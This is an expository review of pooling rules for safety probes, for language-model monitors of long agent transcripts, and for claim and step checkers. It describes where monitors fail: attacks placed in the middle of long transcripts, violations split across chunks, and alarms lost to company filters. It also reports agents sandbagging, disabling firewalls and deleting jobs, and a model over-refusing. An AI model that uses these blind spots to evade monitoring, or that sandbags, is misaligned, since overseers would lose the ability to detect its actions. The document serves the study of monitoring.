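The moving-average probe is trained using the mean of its token scores. In use, it smooths the scores with an exponential moving average and takes the highest value. Each new token gets half the weight, so the smoothing is light. If token scores were independent, it would reduce their standard deviation by only about 42%. A 500-token attack anywhere in the prompt can easily push this average over the threshold, but so can a few odd tokens among 900,000.

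Training with the mean score adds to the problem. A harmless token with a very high score hardly changes the average of a whole text, so training does little to lower that token's score. When the verdict is then based on the maximum score, that one token can decide it. The same weakness appeared in much shorter inputs. The moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security, while the mean probe flagged 8%.

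The next two rows use a rule that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax. A small neural network first turns the activations at token $j$ into a vector $y_j$. Each of the $H$ heads then finds its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these maxima:

$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, (v_h\cdot y_j) .$$

Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, so these probes missed at most one of the long attacks. But the heads can choose different tokens. In a large code repository, one head may pick a word from a file about passwords, and another may pick a network command from a different file. Neither would be suspicious alone, but the probe adds their scores as if the tokens were related.

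Twenty heads may have done so much worse than ten because each head's highest score tends to rise with the length of the prompt, and these increases add up across heads. If a longer prompt raised every maximum by 0.3, the total would rise by 3 with ten heads and by 6 with 20. Kramár and colleagues don't test this explanation, and training may offset some of the effect by making each of the 20 heads contribute less.

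The probe in the sixth row used attention weights in training but maxima in testing. During training, a harmless token could have a high value as long as its attention weight was small enough to keep the product of the two small. Taking the maximum removes the attention weights, so these high values affect the score. The probe flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the ten-head probe that used maxima in both training and testing.

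### Attention inside small windows

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines attention with rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j r_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad S = \max_t \bar r_t .$$

Here $r_j$ is the value of token $j$. The denominator of the softmax weight $a_j$ includes every token in the prompt, but it cancels out of $\bar r_t$ because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Each window's score therefore depends only on its own ten tokens, and the other 900,000 can't dilute it. Averaging also gives one odd token less influence than a plain maximum would, unless that token has most of the attention weight in its window.

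Taking the maximum over windows still gives long prompts more chances for a false alarm, but the false-alarm rate rose only from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.2% on long ones. The probe missed a smaller share of the long attacks (3.0%) than of the short ones (8.6%), although the two sets contain different requests.

Training with windows also made it safer to use maxima later. When the researchers replaced the windows with a maximum for each head at test time, the ten-head version flagged 1.85% of long harmless prompts and missed 1.73% of long attacks. The probe trained with ordinary attention had flagged 44% of long harmless prompts after the same change. In a window of ten tokens, few other tokens can offset a harmless token's high value, so training is more likely to correct it.

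Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem. With them, the attention probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts and missed 1.3% of long attacks. Attention can therefore learn the larger gaps that long prompts require, but only if the training data includes such prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts didn't fit in the training hardware's memory and the system had to keep swapping them in and out.

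An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found another solution. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. In an early winning design, the search rediscovered taking the maximum for each head and added trained weights for combining the heads. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each head. It flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks. The search had an advantage over the hand-built probes because it compared designs partly by their results on long prompts.

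### How firm is the ranking?

The threshold and the overall ranking both depend on how much each kind of error counts. Kramár and colleagues weight the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by 50, the miss rate on attacks by 5, and the false positive rate on harmless questions about security by 2. They average the weighted errors over nine test sets, which also include conversations and disguised attacks.

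However, the published overall errors match a weight of about 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5, and this changes how the probes rank. In the published figures, attention has an error of 3.5% and the ten-head maximum 5.4%, even though attention misses almost nine in ten long attacks. Recalculating with the stated weights gives about 7.3% for attention and 7.0% for the maximum. The mean and the highest moving average also change places, with the mean rising from 6.2% to about 12.3% and the highest moving average going from 8.6% to about 8.5%.

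Changing the weights can also change the threshold and which trained probe the researchers select. They repeated the evaluation with missed attacks counting one fifth as much:

| Pooling rule | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0% | 100% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Highest moving average | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Maximum for each of 10 heads | 3.3% | 3.9% |
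| Maximum for each of 20 heads | 23.4% | 0.9% |
| Attention in training, maximum for each head in use | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The mean and attention fail either way. The false positive rates of the maxima are much less stable. The drop from 44.0% to 3.8% in one row suggests that its first threshold was too low for long prompts. A separate threshold for each range of lengths would address this problem.

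A probe's error also depends on the random starting values, called seeds, used in training. The researchers trained every design with 100 different seeds and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation data. This lowered the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. The choice of design mattered more, since the error with a typical seed ranged from 6.4% for the mean to 2.5% for the best design. For many designs, another seed would have done much better than the selected one. The validation data contained only short prompts, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell which seeds would handle long ones well.

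Designs that take maxima at inference varied most between seeds, so the 82.1%, which comes from one trained probe, may be a poor estimate for 20-head probes in general. The windowed attention probe was a more dependable choice. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their 100 seeds and repeated the selection, it beat the mean every time and ordinary attention more than 99.6% of the time. It tied with the AlphaEvolve design, winning 51% of the time. The version with windows in training and maxima at inference had a slightly lower published error but much wider error bars, so the researchers didn't select it.

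### Later tests with different winners

Studies from late 2026 seem to contradict the case for using the maximum score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for truthfulness in short answers and positive sentiment in the first 120 words of Yelp reviews. They computed a scoring vector from the activations at the last token of each training text. They scored new texts either at the last token alone or at every token, keeping the highest score.

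The maximum did worse than the last token alone in all six combinations of three language models and two properties. Its AUROC was 0.043 to 0.101 lower, with the largest gap for truthfulness in Gemma 3, where the last token scored 0.969. The mean, which used a new scoring vector computed from averaged activations, stayed within 0.016 of the last token. It was slightly better for sentiment, which builds up over a whole review, and slightly worse for truthfulness.

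Most of this loss may come from applying the scoring vector throughout a sentence when it was derived only from activations at the end, which differ from those in the middle. Sadeghi and Becker give this explanation and note that they didn't compute a vector from all token positions. They also tried taking the maximum with a vector based on averaged activations, and it never beat the last token either. But that vector was also tested under a different rule from the one used in training, much like the Gemini probe that switched from attention to maxima.

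The last token's success is harder to reconcile with the results of McKenzie and colleagues, who found that it consistently performed poorly. One difference is that Sadeghi and Becker trained and tested on the same kind of text, so the last token was always the end of an answer or a review excerpt, while the conversations in the earlier study could end in many ways.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) wanted probes that still work after a company replaces its language model. They describe each token by how similar its activations are to those of 600 reference examples, which gives different models a common set of features. When they used these features to recognize unsafe chatbot answers, attention pooling again did worse than the mean, and on one of the two datasets the gap was widest for long answers.

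Flattening probably isn't the main cause of this gap, although it would produce a similar one. On the other dataset, when Bakker and Louizos gave the rarer unsafe answers more influence in training, the largest gap was at medium lengths. With ordinary activations, attention and the mean performed about equally well. They had only 600 training examples per dataset, few of them unsafe, so attention may have had too little evidence to learn which tokens mattered. Giving unsafe answers more influence helped attention considerably, which supports that explanation.

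Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for detecting deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and awareness of high stakes. The best rule depended on the behavior and the data. They also found a source of dilution in very short texts. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that are the same in every conversation. If these markers also get the same scores in both classes, including them cuts the difference between the classes' mean scores by more than half. The researchers left them out of the pooling, which is a simple fix when you know in advance which tokens can't contain evidence.

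### What reconciles the findings

The biggest difference is how much of the text contains the evidence. The stakes of a conversation can depend on all of it, so averaging helps. But whether a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful doesn't depend on the 900,000 tokens of code around it.

The difference between training and use matters as much as length itself. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets where the training and test texts were of the same kind. Ordinary attention was among the best designs on these datasets, with a median AUROC of about 0.98, slightly ahead of the designs that take a maximum. It failed on million-token prompts only when all its training examples had been short. Taking the maximum similarly works badly when the token scores were trained under a different combining rule.

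The studies also used different metrics. McKenzie and colleagues and the three later studies relied mainly on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, while the Gemini results depend on thresholds set on short prompts. An attention probe could rank most long attacks above most long harmless prompts and still miss 88% of the attacks because all the scores had fallen. Its false positive rate was zero, so the threshold could be lowered for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues don't report the AUROC for long prompts alone, so it is unclear how many of the missed attacks a lower threshold would catch.

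## Language models that monitor long agent transcripts

The Gemini probes gave every token a score, so they needed a rule for combining the scores. A second language model can instead read the text and judge directly whether it contains anything dangerous. Companies use such monitors to check AI agents, which may write code and run commands for hours. A coding agent's transcript, which records its messages, commands and results, often exceeds 500,000 tokens.

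If the monitor reads the whole transcript at once, no one has to choose a rule for combining local scores. The monitor still has to combine evidence from across the transcript, and only tests can show how well it does so.

### Four designs

The table compares a single reading with three alternatives. For the costs, it assumes a transcript of 500,000 tokens with 500 evenly spaced actions.

| Design | What the monitor reads | What decides the verdict | Tokens read |
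|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | The whole transcript, once | The model's answer | 500,000 |
| Chunks | Each stretch of the transcript separately | The highest chunk score | 500,000 |
| Repeated readings | Everything so far, after one action in ten | An alarm at any reading | 12.5 million |
| Ledger | The whole transcript to extract facts, then only the facts | A judgment of the facts | Slightly over 500,000 |

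Repeated readings use the most compute because the monitor reprocesses the early actions each time. Reusing computations from the previous reading can reduce this, but the number of verdicts stays the same.

### One reading of the whole transcript

Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, measured how reliable a single reading is by asking Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether long transcripts contained harmful actions. For the easier test, they added an obvious attack, such as sending the user's data to an outside web address, to one of the agent's commands in a harmless record of real coding work. For the harder test, they took transcripts from the MonitorBench collection in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, and padded them with harmless coding work.

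With 800,000 tokens of harmless activity placed before the MonitorBench transcripts, the models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. These factors depend heavily on the original miss rate. For example, a rise from 1% to 30% is a factor of 30 and a rise from 30% to 60% is a factor of 2, though both add about 30 missed attacks per hundred.

Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure the false positive rate precisely. Comparing one model at two lengths is therefore safer than comparing two models, which may differ in how readily they flag transcripts. The models also answered only true or false, so a rise in misses on long transcripts could occur either because the monitor becomes less likely to flag anything or because it no longer detects the attack.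 If the monitor gave a graded score, a separate threshold for long transcripts could fix the first problem but not the second.

The models did worst when the attack was in the middle of the transcript. Taking the maximum or mean of local scores can't produce this effect, because both ignore order. Without extended reasoning, detection fell to 5% when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the attack and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. More reasoning usually helped, but Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra reasoning budget it was given, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget when all the harmless tokens came before the attack.

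Anthropic published similar measurements in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor was again Opus 4.6, and the table shows the share of dangerous transcripts it flagged.

| Test transcripts | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MonitorBench, hard version | 90% | 87% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |
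| Anthropic's own test set, with 200,000 before | 81% | 87% |
| The same, with 400,000 before | 77% | 87% |

The hard MonitorBench set has only 20 transcripts, which the monitor read three times each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the drop to 5% or 32% is far too large for that. However, doubling the harmless text had little or no effect on Anthropic's own test set. The drop in a monitor's performance evidently depends on the attack and its position as well as on the transcript's length.

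One possible cause is competition between similar passages. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) finds that when a model has to retrieve information from a long text, similar passages account for most of the loss that grows with length. In a coding transcript, hundreds of harmless commands resemble the dangerous one and could compete with it. Martin and Roger increased length and the number of similar passages together, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. If similar passages are the main problem, padding a transcript with text from novels would do less harm than padding it with code.

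Martin and Roger also tried inserting a reminder after every tool call (a command or request the agent sends to another program) to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped the monitors find obvious attacks, but not the subtle MonitorBench attacks with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side.

Extra training had equally narrow benefits. Training GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts with planted one-line attacks made it much better at finding other attacks of the same kind, but its improvement on MonitorBench was not statistically significant. Training it to find forbidden payments in artificial company spending logs made it worse on MonitorBench.

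### Chunks with the highest score kept

A simple remedy is to give the monitor shorter texts. A small experiment tried this on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organization METR. Of these, 293 were harmless. In the other 260, according to METR's labels, the agent was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could. The experimenters removed the opening message, which in most of the sandbagging transcripts had told the agent how to behave.

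The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each transcript a score from 0 to 100. It then scored every chunk of 20 consecutive messages separately, and the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. Both versions used a threshold of 50.

| What the agent did | Whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Left the problem partly unsolved | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
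| Refused the task | about 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | few |
| Reasoned about unnecessary aspects of the task | none (both monitors missed all 53) |
| Gave up despite having resources left | none (both monitors missed all 17) |

The whole-transcript monitor caught only one case that the chunked monitor missed. This is a large difference for a model that can find a planted fact anywhere in a million tokens, but judging whether an agent is really trying is harder than finding a sentence. The experimenters suggest that chunking worked best where the deception was concentrated in a few turns, though they didn't measure how concentrated it was.

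Part of the gain may also come from the number of attempts, since chunking gave the monitor several chances to produce a score above 50. Chunking did better on the shorter transcripts too. The experimenters didn't have the monitor read the whole transcript the same number of times and keep its highest score, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from shorter texts and how much from more attempts.

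All the chunked monitor's errors were misses, so it raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1% per transcript. By the false-alarm formula, that rate would grow to almost 10% for transcripts ten times as long.

The experiment tested only one pooling rule, the maximum, and only one chunk size. The experimenters argue that other rules would only have added misses, which is true of the mean or a top-*k* average at the same threshold because neither can exceed the maximum. But noisy-OR can exceed it, and a different threshold might change the comparison for any rule. In the last two rows of the table, the highest chunk score was close to 0, so no reasonable rule could have recovered those cases.

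Chunking also requires a very low false positive rate per chunk. A transcript of 500 messages has 25 chunks, so a 1% false positive rate per transcript allows only about 0.04% per chunk. Raising the threshold may not achieve this, because language models tend to give scores close to 0 or 100. If one harmless chunk in 500 scores 100, about 5% of harmless 25-chunk transcripts will contain one, and no threshold can separate them from real cases.

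### Reading again as the transcript grows

A monitor can reread the transcript from the start after selected actions, which keeps the earlier context that chunking removes. Martin and Roger found that monitors caught more attacks when they read more often, because a recent attack is still near the end of the text, where the monitors noticed it more easily than in the middle.

The false-alarm formula also gives the chance of at least one reading during the ten actions after an attack. The chance is 94% if the system checks a random quarter of all actions, 65% if it checks a tenth, and only 2% if it checks one in 500. Random sampling reduces cost, but the first reading after an attack may come late, when the attack is already in the middle of a long text.

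False alarms add up in the same way. In Anthropic's April report, the Opus 4.6 monitor flagged 0.3% of the internal traffic it read without reasoning and 1% with reasoning. The next table shows how often harmless transcripts would cause an alarm if these were the false positive rates per reading and all readings were independent.

| Rate per reading | 25 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7% | 26% |
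| 1% | 22% | 63% |

These figures are probably too high, because some of the traffic may have been flagged correctly and because successive readings share nearly all their text, so their errors tend to coincide. But with repeated reading, a strange but harmless action stays in the text and every later reading may flag it, whereas a chunked monitor without overlap scores it once.

### Evidence that no chunk contains

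Some violations exist only in a combination of actions. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must not make a transfer of $9,500. It makes three transfers of $3,100 instead, with harmless messages between them.

Suppose that the payments $x_1, x_2, x_3$ fall into separate chunks and that the rule forbids a total above $L$. The violation is

$$x_1+x_2+x_3 > L ,$$

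but a chunked monitor checks each $x_i$ by itself. Each chunk looks like one with an ordinary payment and gets the same low score. The maximum and the mean of three equal scores are both equal to that score, so neither raises an alarm. Adding the suspicion scores would also penalize people who make many legitimate payments. Adding the amounts would work, but the amounts are lost once each chunk has been reduced to a score.

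Larger or overlapping chunks help only if all the payments fit into one of them. Yang and colleagues' other test cases also require information from different places. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a friend, but it sends the money to an address that differs by one letter. In another, a file names Jake as the head of logistics, but the agent pays Olivia.

Putting the user's request at the top of every chunk would reveal the wrong address, but not that Olivia has the wrong job, because that information is in a file the agent read. It also wouldn't reveal the split payments.

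### Facts first, judgment second

Yang and colleagues solve this with a *ledger*. One model reads the full transcript and lists the relevant facts in neutral language, such as the amount and recipient of each payment. A second model receives only this list and gives it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The list puts the three payments next to each other, however far apart they were in the transcript.

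The researchers tested this on simulated banking tasks, lengthened with searches of emails and files. For each malicious transcript, they made a harmless version that differed only in the violation. They measured the *suspicion gap*, the average score of the malicious transcripts minus that of the harmless ones.

The gap fell to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens with a single general reading by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and harmless transcripts sometimes scored higher than malicious ones. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation. The ledger improved detection of payments from the wrong budget for all seven Claude models, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tasks.

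The comparison favors the ledger, because the first model got separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation. The general monitor was told to look for any concerning behavior, and its instructions included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious." A monitor following those instructions might reasonably give a low score to a payment from the wrong budget, even in a short transcript. For that violation and for payments to the wrong person, the general monitor separated the two groups poorly at every length. A single reading with the specific instructions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the ledger.

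The same suspicion gap can also correspond to different detection rates, depending on how widely the scores vary within each group. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a monitor with a gap of 1.5 would catch only about 20% of malicious transcripts at a 1% false positive rate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would catch about 75%.

When Yang and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 to judge the split payments directly, it refused in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on length, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. Asking it to extract facts in neutral wording had the unexpected benefit of avoiding these refusals, but the neutral list sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model gave them a low score.

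A ledger can also omit the decisive fact, and the second model can't recover it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by organizing the original evidence instead of asking a model to summarize it. Their program uses fixed rules to group each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response. It links related groups in a graph and keeps references to the source text. A language model then reads the organized evidence and makes the judgment.

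One test uses 100 real coding sessions in which users later gave feedback on the agent's work. The monitor sees only what happened before the feedback and has to identify the decision the user should have checked, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The graph improved identification scores for seven of eight current models. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose the most, from 0.378 to 0.480, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell slightly, from 0.513 to 0.508.

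The best score was only 0.518 out of a possible 1. Better organization clearly helps, but much of the difficulty remains in the judgment. The test is also about choices that deserve a user's attention, many of them legitimate, so its scores don't measure how well the method would detect deliberate attacks.

### A learned summary of the whole transcript

Someone has to decide which facts matter enough to go in a ledger. *TRACE*, or Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is meant to learn which facts matter from transcripts labeled only as safe or unsafe. It is a different system from the streaming detector of the same name. Hong, Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Sparse evidence occupies only a few steps. Delayed evidence has a meaning that becomes clear only much later. Compositional evidence consists of harmless steps that become dangerous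 together, like the split payments.

The system uses two copies of a language model. The first, the compressor, reads the transcript followed by 16 extra tokens whose starting values come from training. Each extra token can draw on every step, and their final activations form a summary $S$ of 16 vectors. The second copy, the reader, reads the complete transcript again, followed by the summary. It gives the probability that the transcript is unsafe as

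$$p = \sigma\big(w\cdot h_{\text{end}}([E;\,WS])\big) .$$

Here $E$ is the transcript, $W$ converts the summary to the reader's format, $h_{\text{end}}$ is the reader's activation vector at the last position, and $w$ is a trained classifier. Attention pooling takes one weighted average of the pieces. In the compressor, information from different steps can first interact across many layers, so in principle it can detect that three payments belong together.

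MAGE, the main method compared with it in the tests, keeps a written memory of fixed size and updates it after every step. MAGE therefore has to select what to keep before it processes the later steps that could make a detail important. When the first payment of $3,100 appears, nothing in particular suggests that the amount will matter later.

On LongSafety, a collection of long conversations, the researchers increased the context from nothing to more than 8,000 words. *TRACE*'s score on the benchmark's safety measure fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. *TRACE*'s smaller drop supports waiting for the whole text before choosing what to keep. But 8,000 words are roughly 11,000 tokens, less than 2% of the harmless text that Martin and Roger added, so the result is weak evidence of how *TRACE* would handle a full coding session.

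On three other benchmarks, *TRACE* was 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model. The gains were smallest on the benchmark with the shortest transcripts. Removing the summary reduced accuracy on that benchmark from 93.4% to 47.9%, but this experiment exaggerates the value of compression. Training changes only the compressor and the reader's final classifier, so a reader without the summary is almost untrained, and the fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison.

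*TRACE* also needs the complete transcript, and people can't read its 16 vectors. A reviewer who doubts an alarm from a ledger can check the listed payments against the transcript. With *TRACE*, the reviewer has only indirect clues, such as which words received the most attention.

### How companies score transcripts

Anthropic combines several of these designs to monitor agents that its own employees use. The monitoring is *offline*, meaning it reviews actions after they happen. In a February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a monitor that ran on at least 10% of the code changes and commands from one of its agents. At each check, it analyzed the latest action and all the earlier ones.

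This produced about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarms, and a third summarized the remaining transcripts in stages. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

By April, Anthropic had two monitors. The first judged each model output separately, including the model's written reasoning, which makes it a chunked monitor with very small chunks. It covered all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent systems. The second also read the preceding text. It checked a quarter of the potentially consequential tool calls from those systems, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flagged.

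This arrangement compensates for some weaknesses of each design. The first monitor never reads a long transcript, so it can't overlook an action in the middle of one. The second has the earlier context that the first lacks, and it reads most long sessions many times. But split payments can still go undetected if no single output looks suspicious and the second monitor doesn't connect them.

The first monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. If that is the false positive rate per output and errors are independent, a harmless session with 100 outputs has a 70% chance of at least one alarm. The system therefore depends on its later filters, which removed 95% of the second monitor's alarms. When Anthropic hid five attack transcripts in a day's traffic, the filters passed four of them on to the researchers. The filters also dropped two real incidents in which an agent accidentally deleted large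 numbers of computing jobs, probably because they are aimed at more serious risks.

Anthropic's August report describes much stricter filtering. The second stage reduced false positives about 185-fold but lost most of the true positives in two of the tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If one in 1,000 initial alarms is real and the filter keeps 40% of the real ones, the share of correct alarms rises from 0.1% to about 7%. That makes human review much more practical, but reviewers never see 60% of the real cases that the first stage caught.

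The system is also limited by coverage, because a pooling rule can't make up for actions that were never scored. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that only about half of the tokens from common agent systems reached the monitor with full context at some point. It also describes an incident in which an agent outside the monitoring deleted many jobs on a computing cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

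Outsiders have little information for comparing companies. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) found publications on such monitoring only from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged, but this is an easy test if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag test attacks without showing how many of those attacks survive the later filters. The second-stage results that Mowshowitz describes provide some of this missing information. GovAI also asks companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, which matters especially for offline monitoring because the agent's actions have already taken effect.

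## Checking long answers claim by claim and step by step

The monitors in the previous section give high scores to signs of harm, whereas programs that check an answer's facts or reasoning usually give high scores to correct pieces. A strict checker therefore judges the whole answer by its lowest score instead of its highest.

### The minimum is the maximum of the error scores

Let $c_i$ be the correctness score of piece $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $e_i = 1-c_i$ be its error score. Then

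$$\min_i c_i = 1-\max_i e_i .$$

Rejecting an answer because its lowest correctness score is below 0.5 is the same as flagging it because its highest error score is above 0.5. False alarms therefore increase with answer length, as they do when taking the maximum.

### Pooling twice to check facts against a source

To check a summary against the document it summarizes, a program has to pool twice. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, split both texts into sentences and score every pair with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports another. If $E_{ij}$ is the support that source sentence $i$ gives to summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the simpler of their two methods computes

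$$c_j = \max_i E_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j .$$

The maximum makes sense in the first round because one passage is enough to support a claim. In the paper's example, the best matches for three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The mean is 0.67, while the minimum of 0.04 reveals the unsupported third sentence. When the model read the whole document and the whole summary at once, it gave the summary a 91% chance of being supported.

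On six collections of summaries, using the mean sentence score in the second round gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 68.8% for the minimum. The minimum ought to be the right rule, because one unsupported sentence makes a summary inconsistent. Yet even the maximum, which ignores any number of false sentences as long as one is true, reached 69.1%. Most of the summaries had three sentences or fewer, which limited how much the rules could differ. Still, the mean's lead suggests that the score of a single sentence was too noisy to decide the verdict.

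AlignScore, a 2023 successor, had the same weakness. It compares each sentence with source chunks of about 350 tokens, so several neighboring source sentences can together support a claim. It then takes the best match for each sentence and averages the results. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that writing a mountain's height as "2000" instead of "2,000" feet lowered a true sentence's score from 0.98 to 0.02. In a text of ten sentences, that mistake would lower the mean by only about 0.1 but the minimum to 0.02. Wang and colleagues kept the pooling and retrained the scorer on cleaner data, with about a tenth as many examples. The average AUROC over four benchmarks rose from 0.796 to 0.831.

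Long answers cause false alarms if the second round uses the minimum, but long sources make the first round miss errors. A false claim passes if any source passage seems to support it, so a longer source offers more chances for an accidental match. If each source sentence has a 0.1% chance of seeming to support a given false claim, and these accidents are independent, a source of 500 sentences will let about 39% of false claims through.

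Laban and colleagues also built a version that relies less on the single best match. It sorts all of a sentence's matches into 50 bins by score, and a small trained layer converts the counts into one number. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%.

### A share of claims or a yes-or-no verdict

A sentence can be partly true. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" gives the right city and year, but she won two prizes. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a checker for long answers, FActScore was the first method to check long texts by splitting them into "atomic" claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." FActScore reports the share of claims that a reference source supports, which is the mean of yes-or-no claim scores.

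The share and a strict verdict behave very differently as answers get longer. Suppose a chatbot gets 97% of its claims right, the checker rejects 2% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones, and all these errors are independent.

| Claims in the answer | Answers with no false claim | Fully correct answers that a strict checker rejects | Average share reported as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 18% | 95.7% |
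| 50 | 22% | 64% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 5% | 87% | 95.7% |

The reported share is about one percentage point too low at every length. The strict verdict on a 100-claim answer is almost always "contains an error", which is usually true but doesn't help compare two chatbots. A share of 99% is of little use to a reader if the one false claim is the dose of a medicine. That reader needs the list of unsupported claims more than either number.

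The share also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If one of ten sentences contains a wrong date, 90% of the sentences are correct. If the same text yields 30 atomic claims, 97% of them are correct, though a strict verdict would be the same. *ElementCheck* cites earlier work showing that results depend on the size of the claims and how faithfully they reflect the original text. Smaller units also take more work to check, because their number grows quickly in long answers. *ElementCheck* therefore checks factual elements within each sentence and relies less on rewriting the whole text as separate claims.

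### Scoring the steps of a solution

A *process reward model* scores each step of a worked solution, for example to a math problem. One use is *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes several solutions to the same problem and the reward model picks one. This requires combining the step scores into a single score for each solution. *VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a reward model for several subjects, covers the minimum, the mean and the last step's score as options. The product $\prod_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the score of step $i$, is also common. It equals one minus the noisy-OR of the error scores $1 - c_i$, so many slightly doubtful steps can give a solution a low score. Taking the $n$th root for a solution with $n$ steps gives the *geometric mean*, which removes the penalty for having more steps.

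The table compares the rules on three invented solutions.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 steps, one at 0.60 and four at 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 steps, one at 0.10 and 19 at 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

If the scores are accurate, independent probabilities, the chance that all 20 steps in the first solution are correct is 0.54, and the minimum of 0.97 is far too high. But if 0.97 is just the score the model gives every sound step, the product penalizes the first solution only for being written out in many steps. Dilution again distorts the mean, which ranks the third solution above the second even though the third almost certainly contains an error.

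### What a step score means

The best rule depends on what the reward model learned to predict. People can label each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model complete the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The resulting score estimates something else, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes as

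$$q_t = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1,\dots,t) .$$

Each $q_t$ already reflects all the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same doubts repeatedly. Suppose one solution to a hard problem has the values 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98, and another has 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The product and the minimum both rank the second solution higher. The last value correctly ranks the first higher, since that solution has a 98% chance of being right.

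Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. For several models trained on Monte Carlo labels, using the last step's score worked clearly better than taking the product or minimum of the step scores. The product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge.

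They also found that best-of-N selection is a poor test of whether a model can find errors. The next table compares reward models trained on three kinds of labels. The first column of results gives the share of problems solved when each model picked one of eight solutions by the product of its step scores. The second gives the F1 score on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step.

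| Source of the step labels | Problems solved | F1 for the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rankings are reversed. (Choosing the most common of the eight answers solved 66.2%.) One reason is that solutions sometimes reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a model that correctly rejects it loses points.

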